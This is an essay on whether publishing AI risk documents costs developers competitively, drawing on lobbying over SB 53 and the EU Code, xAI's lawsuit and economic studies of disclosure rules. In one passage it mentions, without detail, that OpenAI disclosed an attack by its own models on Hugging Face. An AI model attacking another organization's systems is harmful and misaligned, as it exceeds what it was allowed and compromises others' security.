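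These vendors all worked at firms with 200 employees or fewer, selling products such as survey tools and chatbots for permit offices. Their fears are probably sincere, but a firm whose main asset is a set of prompts would lose more by describing its methods than OpenAI would by describing a test for bioweapons knowledge.

### The trade groups' objections to the state laws

The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, objects to SB 53's redaction rules even though they let developers remove trade secrets. In *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), CCIA policy managers Aodhan Downey and Kyle Sepe argue that not asking for sensitive information works better than making developers justify redactions. They would exempt trade secrets, cybersecurity information and "other confidential or proprietary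 information".

The sensitive passage stays private under both SB 53 and CCIA's alternative, so rivals would see no more of it under SB 53. The alternative would mainly spare the developer from writing a justification that somebody might dispute. Readers also couldn't see that anything was missing. A justification could conceivably reveal something itself, but SB 53 requires only as much explanation as the reason for secrecy allows. The alternative's exemption for "confidential" information would also be very broad, since a company can treat almost any internal document as confidential.

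Most of CCIA's other objections concern legal risk and the work of complying. The version of New York's RAISE Act that it opposed set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations, compared with up to $1 million per violation in California. Downey and Sepe also argue that mandatory outside audits would add costs without making models safer.

They also complain that both states overlook smaller developers, whose models can be just as risky. Their argument is about safety, but wider coverage would also mean fewer rivals could read large companies' reports without publishing their own.

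*California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry*, a column from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, also warns that detailed transparency reports under SB 53 "could expose trade secrets or vulnerabilities" and impose heavy compliance burdens. The columnist endorses this passage as accurate but discloses that ChatGPT largely wrote it. The column gives no example of a secret that a report would expose, so it adds almost nothing to the evidence on competitive harm.

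### What Google and Microsoft wanted to leave out of the EU Code

Company submissions on the drafts of the EU's Code of Practice are much more specific. Several are public because Google and Microsoft also sent them to German ministries and listed them in the German parliament's lobby register. Google Germany's entry, Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025), includes two February 2025 papers on the second draft. One is Google's two-page *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*. The other, *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, is marked "confidential" and was written on behalf of several unnamed AI developers.

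Microsoft's German subsidiary listed its own papers in Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025). It sent *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft* in February 2025 and *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* in April. Several passages in the February paper match the joint paper almost word for word, so Microsoft may have been one of the unnamed companies, or both papers may have drawn on the same industry draft.

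| Information the drafts asked for | Who objected | What they wanted instead |
|---|---|---|
| How the model's architecture departs from standard designs | Joint paper; Microsoft on the second and third drafts | Removal; in April, Microsoft offered to describe the effects on the model's behavior |
| Each step or stage of training | Joint paper; Microsoft, second draft | Removal |
| Number of parameters, the values a model learns in training | Joint paper; Google | Broad size bands |
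| Methods for generating synthetic training data | Microsoft, third draft | Removal |
| Number of data points in training and test data | Microsoft, third draft | Ranges |
| Computing power needed to run the model | Joint paper; Microsoft on the second and third drafts | Estimated bands (joint paper); removal (Microsoft) |
| Descriptions of all tests and their results | Joint paper | A general statement about testing |
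| Near-misses, meaning incidents that almost happened | Microsoft, third draft | Voluntary reporting |

Under the economic models, a developer would have reason to protect several of these items, including training methods and the computing power needed to run a model. In February, Microsoft objected to publishing the computing figure, saying that readers might misinterpret it because developers had no standard way to measure it. By April, the summary of its new paper listed the figure among items that "implicate trade secrets". Both reasons could be true, but the change shows how easily a company can add a trade-secret claim to an existing objection.

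The objection to publishing test results is harder to accept. The joint paper calls them "likely" to include trade secrets and proposes replacing them with a general statement about testing. Yet developers already publish many test results in system cards, apparently without giving up much to competitors. A narrower exemption for new test methods would have addressed the strongest version of the concern. Microsoft did not mention competitors when it objected to reporting near-misses. It argued that the category was unclear and went beyond the AI Act, and that companies should focus their resources on confirmed incidents.

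The joint paper also opposed a requirement to share risk-assessment tools and best practices, citing intellectual property and competition. Sharing has a real proprietary cost if a company spent heavily on a tool that its rivals would then get for free, although the paper does not discuss how the company would benefit from safer rivals. The companies wanted to bar outside assessors from publishing results without the developer's consent, arguing that publication could discourage cooperation.

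These submissions are an imperfect guide to how much publication would hurt the companies, because much of the documentation was for the AI Office or for businesses building on the models. A regulator that keeps information confidential doesn't pass it on to competitors, though the companies could still fear leaks, and some of those businesses are also rivals. The companies would presumably object even more strongly to publishing the same material.

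Industry became less hostile as the Code changed. In July 2025, BSA (2025), a software trade association whose members include Microsoft, welcomed improvements in the final version, and the news agency Agence Europe singled out the Code's protection of trade secrets. Google had warned in its summary that excessive disclosure could cause "economic damage", but it signed the final Code. The lobbying may have removed some of the provisions Google feared most, so its signature doesn't prove that the warning was exaggerated.

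### Staff time

The companies also complained about the work involved. Google's summary argues that drafting and releasing reports every six months "keeps essential personnel away from core business". Microsoft's February paper predicts that six-monthly assessments would take safety engineers and researchers away from other work to produce redundant documents. The joint paper asks for annual assessments instead, and for companies to rerun evaluations only after material changes to a model.

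None of these papers gives a figure in hours or money. The appliedAI Institute's *Code of Practice Position Paper* expects compliance to require "significant institutional and financial resources" and asks the AI Office to assess the ongoing costs, particularly for smaller developers, but the relevant passage gives no figure either.

Most of this cost comes from assessing risk and reporting to the AI Office, which a company would have to do even if it published nothing. Publication mainly adds the cost of legal review and redaction, much of which a developer could avoid by publishing the whole document. Similarly, it was cheaper for British companies to file their full accounts than to prepare a version with figures left out.

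### xAI's suit over training data

The most detailed public dispute over AI trade secrets concerns a different California law, AB 2013. Since January 1, 2026, it has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, how many data points they contain, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether it cleaned them. Developers may give dataset sizes as ranges. The law applies to developers of any size, so small rivals have to publish too.

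Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI) sued California's attorney general on December 29, 2025, over AB 2013, the state's training data disclosure law. According to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026), the company claims the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods for cleaning them, as trade secrets. In the complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI argues that such details are "valuable precisely because they are not public". In a later motion, quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, it says the law "hands competitors a roadmap" for developing and training models like its own.

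xAI makes three constitutional claims. It argues that California is taking its trade secrets without compensation, the kind of claim Monsanto made over its pesticide data, that the law compels it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and that the law is too vague. Only the first depends on the information having commercial value as a secret. xAI could win on the other two even if the summaries taught its rivals nothing.

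On March 4, 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. In the order, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), he criticized xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals" about the AI industry. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that he found the takings claim too abstract but accepted that xAI faced a credible enough threat of enforcement to sue.

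Bernal left open whether training data can be a trade secret. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as finding "a distinct possibility" that xAI would prevail, which fell short of the likelihood it needed to show. Describing a secret precisely in open court would reveal it, but courts can accept such details under seal, so this difficulty only partly excuses the lack of specifics.

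By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had already complied by releasing their summaries, Hattingh notes in a commentary on the case. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, describes OpenAI's as a list of broad sources, such as public material, partnership data, information from users and synthetic data. xAI has posted a summary with similarly broad categories, and a competitor would find little guidance in either one.

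xAI's better argument is about what California might demand next. In its appeal, it argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. That is plausible if the account names an unusual archive or a supplier that nobody else has approached, but much less so if it says "public internet data". California replies that the law asks only for high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified any specific secret it would have to publish. When the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard the case on November 18, 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyers where its power to demand information would end.

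More detailed summaries would also increase xAI's legal exposure. Developers must disclose whether their datasets contain material protected by intellectual property rights, and Popular AI explains how an illustrator could use the named sources to investigate whether xAI had trained its chatbot, Grok, on their drawings. Naming an archive could therefore help a copyright owner's lawyer as much as a competitor, so it is hard to tell whether xAI worries more about lawsuits or competition.

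The appeals court had not ruled by November 28. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law temporarily. The rest of the case is on hold, and the disclosure duty remains in force. The result could still affect risk documents. The LawAI commentary warns that if the court accepts xAI's First Amendment arguments, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would be called into question. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear the appeal could have this effect even if xAI loses.

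### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

In the 1990s, many American companies made a similar complaint when the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets US accounting standards, wanted a rule requiring them to break down their results by line of business in more detail. The companies said this would help competitors, but managers may also have wanted to avoid exposing divisions that were doing badly.

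Ying Zhou of the University of Connecticut tested these explanations in a 2022 study, which she summarizes in *Do Companies Lobby Against Mandatory Disclosure to Protect Proprietary Information?* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. She found that the companies that complained were profitable, growing and in competitive markets. They were also more likely to report research spending and less likely to allocate money inefficiently among their divisions. This is nearly the opposite of what she expected if managers were hiding bad divisions, which was that the companies would be less profitable and waste money propping up weak businesses. Share prices reacted negatively around the time of the proposal, and companies that later had to change their reporting subsequently performed worse than those that did not.

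Zhou concludes that the stated fear of competitors was largely genuine. She also found that trade associations were more likely to lobby when the rule would affect more of their members, which suggests they were passing on members' concerns. This is some reason to take groups like CCIA seriously.

But companies have also hidden their motives for opposing rules. Zhou cites a 1996 study in which Dechow, Hutton and Sloan examined corporate lobbying against a rule that would have made companies count executives' stock options as an expense. Lobbyists argued that the rule would hurt companies' performance. The researchers concluded that top executives mainly wanted to avoid public scrutiny of their pay.

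The two cases differ in how much a competitor could learn. A rival can use profits by line of business to see which markets are worth entering, but it learns very little from the cost of executives' stock options. By that standard, developers' claims of competitive harm are quite credible for architecture and synthetic data, and less so for test results.

Zhou's comparison of companies would be less helpful for AI. Nearly every frontier developer is growing quickly, spends heavily on research and faces strong competition, so even an insincere objector would fit the profile of a sincere one. A better test would be whether developers with worse safety records lobby harder against disclosure.

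OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, changed its position in August 2026. After more than seven months under the law, it became the first major AI lab to ask for changes to it, according to Constantin. It wanted SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require monitoring of those models for serious incidents and stronger cybersecurity throughout development. The existing law had not required OpenAI to disclose its models' attack on Hugging Face, so the company had done so voluntarily.

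This suggests that OpenAI did not find the law very harmful to its business, but it is weaker evidence about the harm from publishing risk documents. The changes Constantin describes concern monitoring and security, and none would make a developer publish a fuller risk report or remove a redaction. OpenAI had already been embarrassed by disclosing its own incident, so it had less to lose from a rule that would place the same duties on its competitors. It may also have hoped to prevent stricter legislation. It asked for a narrow definition of a serious incident, limited to conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

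## What happened when disclosure rules or trade-secret law changed

A company can sincerely fear its competitors and still overestimate how much they would gain from reading its documents. Some of the best evidence on this comes from natural experiments, in which a change in laws or rules affects some firms and not others, so researchers can compare them. The experiments most relevant to AI developers concern employees who join competitors, the profits of companies' separate divisions, the accounts of small European firms, and patent applications.

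### When courts kept employees from joining competitors

To find out who buys from a rival, a company can read the rival's annual report or hire the rival's sales director. Courts in some US states have made such hiring harder through the inevitable disclosure doctrine. It lets a judge stop someone from taking a job with a competitor on the grounds that the person could not do it without using the old employer's trade secrets. The doctrine can apply even to employees who never signed a noncompete agreement.

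*The Long Shadow Of Inevitable Disclosure* (Dogan and Slater, 2023) describes the classic case, *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995). A senior sales executive in a sports drink division accepted a similar job at a direct competitor. He knew his employer's strategic goals for the coming year in detail, and a federal appeals court agreed that this knowledge would inevitably shape his advice to the competitor. The court upheld an order that kept him out of the new job for five and a half months.

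*Trade Secrets Law and Corporate Disclosure* (Li, Lin and Zhang, 2018) compares firms in states whose courts had just adopted the inevitable disclosure doctrine with firms in states whose courts had not. State courts have adopted the doctrine at different times since the 1970s. After adoption, firms disclosed less about who their customers were. The effect was stronger in volatile industries, in industries where new competitors were more likely to enter, and among firms that relied less on outside financing and so had less to gain from pleasing investors.

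Better legal protection made firms more secretive because keeping a fact out of the annual report achieves more when rivals can't easily learn it another way. If a competitor can get the names of a company's biggest customers by hiring its sales director, the company loses little by printing them. Once courts block the hire, printing the names gives the competitor information it could not easily have obtained.

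This is stronger evidence than a simple comparison of secretive and open companies. A judge who rules on one executive's new job is presumably not reacting to how other firms in the state write their annual reports, so the ruling makes secrecy more valuable to those firms while leaving most of their reasons for disclosing unchanged. Looking at customer names also strengthens the evidence. A company knows who its customers are, so it cannot be leaving the names out because it lacks the information, as a company can in Dye's model. The names also matter more to competitors than to shareholders, so a manager who leaves them out is probably not trying to hide poor performance.

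Other studies of the doctrine found that its effect depends on the type of information. *The effect of trade secrets law on stock price synchronicity* (2021) also found less proprietary information in annual reports after courts recognized the doctrine. But *The effect of trade secrets protection on disclosure of forward‐looking financial information* found that managers began to forecast earnings more often and further ahead. Firms may be replacing one type of disclosure with another. Glaeser (2018), in *The Effects of Proprietary Information on Corporate Disclosure and Transparency*, found that firms that began to rely more on trade secrets disclosed less proprietary information and more of other kinds. An AI developer could do the same by writing more about its safety committees and less about its methods, and its documents might even get longer.

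The main weakness of this research is that it is hard to say which states have adopted the doctrine, so a study can put firms in the wrong comparison group. Dogan and Slater note that courts often use the doctrine's language when they are enforcing an ordinary noncompete agreement. If adoption means blocking someone from a job to prevent a misuse of secrets that has not happened yet, they count only a handful of states that have adopted it and two that have definitively rejected it. But according to Written Description (2018), a blog on intellectual property research, California and "many other states" have rejected it.

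The doctrine also affected share prices. Qiu and Wang's *Does Knowledge Protection Benefit Shareholders?* found that they rose when courts adopted the doctrine and fell when courts rejected it. This confirms that investors thought the rulings mattered, but a company whose prospects have improved may also change its disclosures for reasons unrelated to secrecy.

Even if none of this affected the results, Li and colleagues measured what firms stopped disclosing, not what they would have lost by disclosing it.

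### When American companies had to split up their profits

Evidence from SFAS 131, an accounting rule that many American companies lobbied against in the 1990s, comes closer to measuring losses. The rule also closely resembles a proposal to publish existing documents.

An older rule, SFAS 14, asked companies to report their results by industry, but it defined "industry" so loosely that many reported all their business as one. In a Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) study of almost 7,000 public companies, cited by *CFO*, about 75% said they operated in only one industry segment between 1985 and 1991. SFAS 131, which companies widely adopted in 1998, required them to publish the breakdown their managers used to run the business. According to UConn School of Business' *Disclosing Too Much Info Can Harm a Company's Competitive Edge* (2018), FASB argued that companies could supply the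 extra information promptly and inexpensively.

FASB may well have been right about preparation costs, but Zhou's study of the companies that complained suggests that the competitive costs were larger. An early version tracked 138 of them. Because FASB weakened the rule before adopting it, some could go on reporting the same segments as before, and Zhou used these as the comparison group. The companies that had to change fell behind the others only after the rule took effect. In the published version, *Proprietary Costs and Corporate Lobbying Against Changes in Mandatory Disclosure*, the effect was larger for companies that had to add more segments.

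On the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Zhou attributes the decline to slower sales growth and smaller profit margins. Companies with unusually high margins seem to have accepted lower ones to protect their market share, while other companies lost more of theirs. The 2018 version had found little change in sales growth and a rise in selling and administrative costs per dollar of sales. Tougher competition might produce either pattern, but because the two versions differ, the explanation is less certain than the decline itself.

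Companies that had not themselves lobbied also did worse after having to change their reporting, but only in industries whose trade associations had complained of competitive harm. In other industries, companies that had to change did no worse than the rest. For this rule, complaints were a fairly good guide to which industries would be harmed.

The study's main weakness is that the companies that had to change were not chosen at random. They had been combining more of their divisions, and they may have differed from the comparison group in other ways. Zhou found that performance diverged only after the rule took effect, which makes this less worrying, but some other event of the late 1990s could still have hurt those companies more.

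The rule also exposed differences in profit that combined figures had concealed. Ettredge, Kwon and colleagues (2006), in *The Effect of SFAS No. 131 on the Cross-Segment Variability of Profits*, found that reported profits varied more between segments after the rule. Suppose a company has two divisions of equal size, one with a profit margin of 20% and the other with a margin of 4%. Before the rule, it reports a single margin of 12%. Afterward, competitors can see which business is worth entering and shareholders can see which is badly run. Li and colleagues cite the accounting scholar Christian Leuz for the general point that, when a company's average profit is public, it cannot hide a good division without hiding a bad one too.

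In 2007, Philip Berger and Rebecca Hann tried to separate the two motives by comparing the segments companies reported under the new rule with those they had reported under the old one. They found that companies with signs of poor management had been hiding divisions with low profits. Their evidence that companies had been hiding high profits from competitors was mixed.

A 2018 conference version of Zhou's study, *Proprietary Costs, Agency Costs, and the Heterogeneity in the Economic Consequences*, supports both explanations. Companies that had complained about competitors did worse after the rule, while those that had opposed it without mentioning competitors did better. The second group also allocated money among their divisions better than before, presumably because shareholders could now see where it was going. The average effect across all the companies could have been near zero even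 though the rule badly hurt some of them.

A passage in an AI risk report could have the same double effect. If it describes how a safeguard failed, a competitor might learn something about building safeguards, and a regulator might learn that the developer had been careless.

### When small European firms had to publish their accounts

*Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation* (Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke, 2019) comes closest to isolating the cost of publication. EU rules require limited-liability companies to prepare full accounts, but countries may let smaller private companies publish only an abbreviated balance sheet with short notes. An exempt company still prepares the full accounts for itself and its shareholders, so the exemption changes what competitors can read but not what the company has to write.

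The EU sets a maximum size for exempt companies, which for much of the period was around 50 employees, €4 million in assets and €8 million in sales. Countries can set lower limits. The same limit affects industries differently. For example, a limit on employees subjects more companies to the rules in an industry that needs many workers than in one that relies on machines.

Breuer and colleagues used these differences to compare innovation across industries in up to 26 countries from 2000 to 2018. They took the typical mix of company sizes in each industry across Europe and calculated what share would exceed each country's limits. They avoided using the actual share of companies that had to publish because a boom in an industry could both increase innovation and push its companies over the limit. They measured innovation with an official survey that companies answer in confidence, so companies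 had little reason to hide their projects.

One study found that requiring another 10 percentage points of an industry's companies to publish reduced the share that innovated by 1.8 points, from an average of 38%. The average company's spending on innovation was 16% lower. But the industry's total spending did not fall, because a few companies, probably large ones, spent more.

Publishing hurt the companies that did it and helped others. When Breuer and colleagues separated the effect of an industry's own reporting from that of its competitors, customers and suppliers, the loss from its own reporting was larger, at 2.3 points, and reporting by the others increased innovation. They suggest that published accounts show large national companies which small firms have found a profitable niche. Large companies do seem to look at these accounts, as 48% of private European firms in a survey cited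 by the paper said they had downloaded a competitor's.

Germany had required limited-liability companies to publish accounts since the 1980s but barely enforced the rule, and only 5% to 10% complied. In 2007 it set up a central register and began fining companies that did not file. Compliance rose above 90%, and the accounts of more than 900,000 companies became public for the first time. Breuer and colleagues compared local industries made up mostly of limited-liability companies with those where more firms had legal forms the reform did not affect.

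Innovation fell more where most firms were limited-liability companies, particularly in local markets with only a few firms. Some of those firms appear to have stopped innovating. Profit margins also fell, as did the share of sales from products new to the market. Total spending on innovation fell in these local markets but not in the Europe-wide comparison, probably because a county-level study misses gains by companies elsewhere.

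The survey sets a low bar for innovation, since a product or process only has to be new to the company. However, the decline also appeared in products new to the market and in innovations companies had developed themselves, and it did not appear in imitations. The German reform also came just before the financial crisis, but Breuer and colleagues checked whether tighter credit could explain their results and concluded that it did not.

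A bigger problem for applying the results to AI is that the largest European companies had to publish full accounts everywhere. Extending the duty to smaller companies let the large ones read more accounts without disclosing anything new themselves. Breuer and colleagues cannot tell whether large companies gained because of their size or because the rule did not add to their duties. SB 53 instead exempts smaller developers from most of its duties. If the large European companies gained because they had no new duties, SB 53 should help small AI companies at the expense of large ones, but if they gained because of their size, OpenAI and Google are less likely to lose out.

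Making public documents easier to find may also harm the companies that published them. Breuer and colleagues cite two studies of EDGAR, the online database where the US Securities and Exchange Commission publishes company filings. One found that companies reduced their research spending and patenting after EDGAR made their financial statements more widely available. The other found that total patenting rose in the affected industries. As in Europe, wider disclosure may have benefited the industry as a whole at the expense of individual companies.

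### When patent applications became public sooner

Patents are a better comparison than company accounts for the technical parts of a risk document, because a patent application explains how an invention works, while accounts show competitors where they could make money.

The US Patent and Trademark Office used to publish applications only when it granted the patent. Since late November 2000, the American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 has required it to publish most new applications after 18 months, about 20 months earlier on average than before. While Congress was considering the change, 26 Nobel laureates wrote to the Senate to warn that it would discourage invention.

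Congress let inventors opt out of early publication if they were not seeking a patent abroad, where it was already the norm. Among applications filed up to 2005 that later became patents, about half were ineligible because they had a foreign counterpart. For the other half, inventors chose early publication about 85% of the time. Small American inventors, whom the opt-out was supposed to protect, chose secrecy 16.9% of the time, about as often as large American companies (16.4%). Small inventors did not use the opt-out to protect their best work either. Of their 198 patents from 2001 that ranked in the top percentile for later citations, only one had stayed secret until it was granted.

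This suggests that the warnings exaggerated how much early publication would hurt inventors, at least those who wanted a patent. But an inventor who needs secrecy can choose not to apply for a patent, so the figures leave out the inventions whose publication would hurt their inventors most. Secrecy was also about twice as common in computing and communications as in chemicals, and AI is presumably closer to computing.

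*Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2023) compared American patents with "twin" European patents on the same inventions, which the European Patent Office had always published after 18 months. The researchers' CEPR summary for a general audience, also titled *Patent publication and innovation*, reports that after the change the American patents received nearly 15% more citations from later patents than their twins did. The first citation also came 25% sooner. Very similar patents overlapped less than before, and inventors abandoned fewer applications, which suggests that fewer people were wasting effort on things already invented.

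The European twins became public after 18 months anyway, so this comparison measures what happened when the same information also appeared in the American system. Hegde and colleagues therefore regard their estimates as a lower bound on the effects of patent disclosure. This also suggests that an AI document that is already public can reach many more readers when someone publishes it in a more convenient place.

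More citations mean that other inventors learned something, which could be bad for the original inventor. The evidence on research spending is more reassuring. The law brought publication forward the most in fields where the wait for a patent had been longer. In the working paper, Hegde and colleagues found that firms in those fields increased their research spending by 4% for each standard deviation of extra delay. These firms had to reveal their own work earlier, but they also saw their competitors' work earlier. *Can Disclosure Regulation Impede Innovation?* (Valentine, 2019) describes the same trade-off between losing lead time and learning from others. A later study by Kim and Valentine, which Breuer and colleagues cite, found evidence of both effects.

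The main weakness of the spending result is that it covers large public companies, which may be better than small ones at using what they read. It is also weak evidence of what an individual firm would lose by publishing alone, because the law made nearly everyone publish earlier.

### Why the wider research is inconclusive

Unlike these studies, most research on proprietary costs has had no change in law to use. Researchers usually compare companies to see whether those that disclose less face more competition. Li and colleagues, drawing on a 2011 article by Berger, explain why this approach has not settled the question.

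The first difficulty is measuring competition. Many studies use industry concentration, the share of sales that goes to the biggest firms, but in the economic models a concentrated industry can have either higher or lower proprietary costs. The data are also often poor. One common source covers only listed companies, and a 2009 study found that adding private companies overturned many earlier results. Industry concentration also proved a poor guide in Dedman and Lennox's British survey.

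Even a good measure of competition may also reflect how much investors need each company's report. In an industry with many companies, investors can learn about one from the others' reports, so each has less to gain by publishing its own. A company might then stay silent because few people would be interested in its report, rather than because of competitors.

Researchers have also studied disclosures that competitors hardly need. Li and colleagues give the example of an earnings forecast that a company issues shortly before announcing its actual earnings. Investors care about the forecast, but it is unclear how a rival could use it. AI researchers could make the same mistake if they counted every missing benchmark score as a protected secret.

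Finally, withholding information shows that a company expects disclosure to cost it something, but not how much. Suppose that naming a customer would save a company $10,000 in financing costs. If the company keeps the name secret to protect itself from competitors, it must expect disclosure to cost it more than $10,000, but the expected loss could be $11,000 or $11 million. Similarly, a redacted passage doesn't show how much the developer expected to lose by publishing it.

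Disclosure also benefits companies, so the net effect of a rule is hard to predict. Breuer and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Leuz and Wysocki as part of a large literature finding that mandatory reporting makes it easier for companies to raise money. Breuer and colleagues found some sign of this in Germany, but it was too small to offset the harm to innovation. A leading AI developer might gain even less, since investors can already ask for information privately before they commit billions of dollars.

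### Which findings apply to AI risk documents

The most directly relevant finding is that publishing a document can help competitors even when it takes little extra work. SFAS 131 required companies to disclose information their managers already used, and the European rules required them to publish accounts they had already prepared. In both cases, companies that had to publish did worse afterward.

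The size of the European effect does not apply to frontier AI. The small firms that cut back on innovation had been earning good profits in markets that larger companies had overlooked. Companies already know that advanced AI is a promising market, so OpenAI's risk report does not reveal an overlooked one. Accounts and segment reports also mainly cover profits, which risk documents rarely discuss. The closest equivalents to profit figures in AI would be figures on the cost of running a model or on how much a developer gains from using an unreleased model internally.

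Customer names are a closer match for the most sensitive parts of a risk document, because both are specific facts that a competitor can act on. The study of the inevitable disclosure doctrine makes it more believable that a developer would withhold a data supplier's name or the details of a training method to protect itself from rivals. It offers little support for withholding the result of a standard safety test.

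The same study gives a reason to expect lower competitive costs in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based. California rejects the inevitable disclosure doctrine. Courts elsewhere have often rejected it too, because they think an employer who wanted this protection should have put it in the contract (Shoemaker, 2025, *How the FTC Ban on Noncompetes Will Impact Use of the Inevitable*), but California also treats almost all noncompete agreements as unenforceable. An AI researcher there can leave one lab and soon start work at another. Trade-secret law still forbids using the old employer's secrets, but the researcher will remember which experiments failed. If competitors already learn a good deal this way, they have less to learn from a published report.

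The patent evidence is encouraging about rules that cover everyone, but it needs more caution because an inventor who publishes can get a legal monopoly in return. A developer that describes a new monitoring method in a risk report gets no such right, and any competitor may copy the method the same day unless the developer has patented it. However, a developer can benefit when competitors copy its safety methods, whereas few inventors want rivals to copy their product.

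The timing also differs, because patent applications stay secret for 18 months, long enough for an AI developer to replace its best model several times. Inventors' willingness to publish after that delay does not show that AI developers could publish technical details on the day of a release with equally little competitive harm.

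## What listed companies black out in contracts they must file

AI developers who publish under SB 53 can black out passages that would help a rival. Companies listed on American stock exchanges have long been able to make similar redactions in the contracts they file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Enough companies have done so for researchers to study which ones redact, how investors respond and what happened when the SEC stopped checking redactions in advance.

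### How a company redacts a contract

A listed company must publish its material contracts, those important enough to affect an investor's view of the company, unless it signed them in the ordinary course of business. The company announces a contract within four days of signing and files the text then or with its next regular report, according to SMU Cox's *Redacted* (2023).

Some of the terms companies black out would interest competitors. In one aircraft purchase agreement, American Airlines blacked out the description of the planes, the delivery details, the price and the payment terms. The price would have interested another airline negotiating with the same manufacturer.

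Until April 2019, a company that wanted to hide terms in a contract it had to file with the SEC needed to apply for "confidential treatment". It filed the contract without those passages and sent the SEC an application that identified each one, gave a legal ground for keeping it secret and explained why investors did not need it. Each passage had to be immaterial to investors, and publishing it had to threaten competitive harm. SEC staff reviewed the application and could question it before granting an order.

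Since then, companies have decided for themselves what to leave out. They still mark each gap with brackets and state on the first page that they have omitted something. SEC staff check a selection of filings and can ask for the full text and the company's reasons. If the reasons are poor, staff can ask the company to refile the contract with the passages restored. Skadden's *Guide to Maintaining Confidentiality of Commercially Sensitive Information in Agreements* (2023) advises companies to request the return or destruction of any full copy they send to the staff.

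When it adopted the change, the SEC said that applications placed a large burden on companies in money, staff time and delayed transactions, and that it expected investors to lose very little. *Do firms follow the SEC's confidential treatment protocols?* (Saavedra, 2023) casts doubt on the first claim, describing applications as relatively inexpensive and usually successful.

In comments on the proposal, CII and Public Citizen warned that companies would redact more than the SEC would have allowed. Commissioner Robert Jackson voted against the rule for a similar reason. In his *Statement on Final Rules Implementing FAST Act* (2019), he argued that investors would face more uncertainty without the assurance that SEC staff had reviewed the redactions.

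The SEC loosened the rules again in November 2020. It dropped the competitive harm condition after the Supreme Court clarified what "confidential" means, according to the law review article *Silent Treatment* (2023). A redaction in a recent contract therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a rival could use the missing words.

| | SEC rules before April 2019 | SEC rules since April 2019 | California SB 53 |
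|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | SEC staff, on the company's application | The company | The developer |
| What it may remove | Immaterial details that would cause competitive harm | Immaterial details; until the 2020 change, only if they would cause competitive harm | Trade secrets, security-sensitive matter and whatever other law protects |
| What readers see | Marked gaps and a standard statement | The same | A description and justification of each redaction, as far as secrecy allows |
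| Who can check | Staff, before deciding | Staff, by asking for the full text afterward | The developer keeps the full text for five years, but the redaction clause gives no procedure for requesting it |

SB 53 requires a fuller public explanation of redactions than the SEC does, but it has no equivalent of the SEC's materiality condition, which stops listed companies from hiding terms that investors need, even if rivals would benefit from seeing them. Under SB 53, an AI developer may remove a trade secret even if readers need it to judge a safety claim. Hattingh's proposed public interest exception would address this problem.

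The SEC's rules may change again. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, Atkins (2026) invited comments by April 13, 2026, on how to revise the wider set of disclosure rules so that companies no longer have to publish immaterial information.

### Who redacts and how investors respond

*Redacted Disclosure* (Verrecchia and Weber, 2006) studied redactions the SEC had approved. Companies were more likely to redact if they were in a competitive industry or losing money, and less likely when they were issuing long-term debt. The result for competitive industries suggests companies were protecting secrets. The result for losses is harder to interpret, since a struggling company may be especially vulnerable to rivals or may have more to hide.

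Redaction also made the shares harder to trade. Dealers buy shares for slightly less than they sell them for, and they widen this gap if they suspect that some traders know more than they do. Verrecchia and Weber found that the part of the gap due to this suspicion grew when companies redacted. Fewer shares changed hands, and the market became less able to absorb large orders.

The best figures on the drawbacks of redaction for a company come from initial public offerings (IPOs), a company's first sale of shares to the public. *Redacting Proprietary Information at the Initial Public Offering* (Boone, 2016) describes a study by Boone, Ioannis Floros and Shane Johnson of 2,199 companies that went public from 1996 through 2011. About 40% redacted at least one contract. These companies were younger, spent more on research, had venture capital backing and were in more competitive industries. They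 also took 13 days longer on average to go public.

Newly listed shares usually rise on their first day, which means the company sold them for less than investors would have paid. The average rise in the sample was about 21%. Boone and co-authors estimate that redaction added about seven percentage points to the rise, after adjusting for other known causes. For a company selling $100 million of shares, seven points would shift $7 million from the existing owners to the buyers.

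Many companies evidently thought secrecy was worth the penalty. They seem to have expected it, because they raised proportionately more of their money in later share sales, once investors had seen some results. If they redacted only to protect secrets, the penalty gives a rough minimum for the harm they expected from publication, an estimate most research on disclosure cannot provide. But redacting companies were also younger and did more research, so they may have been harder to value for reasons the adjustments missed.

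Over the next three years, the companies that had redacted were more profitable than others in their industries, and their sales grew faster. This suggests that most of them were not hiding bad news. Secrecy may not have caused their success, though, because companies with better products also have more secrets to protect. Their share prices were unusually volatile at first, but the difference disappeared by the fourth year, as investors learned from the companies' results what the contracts had left out.

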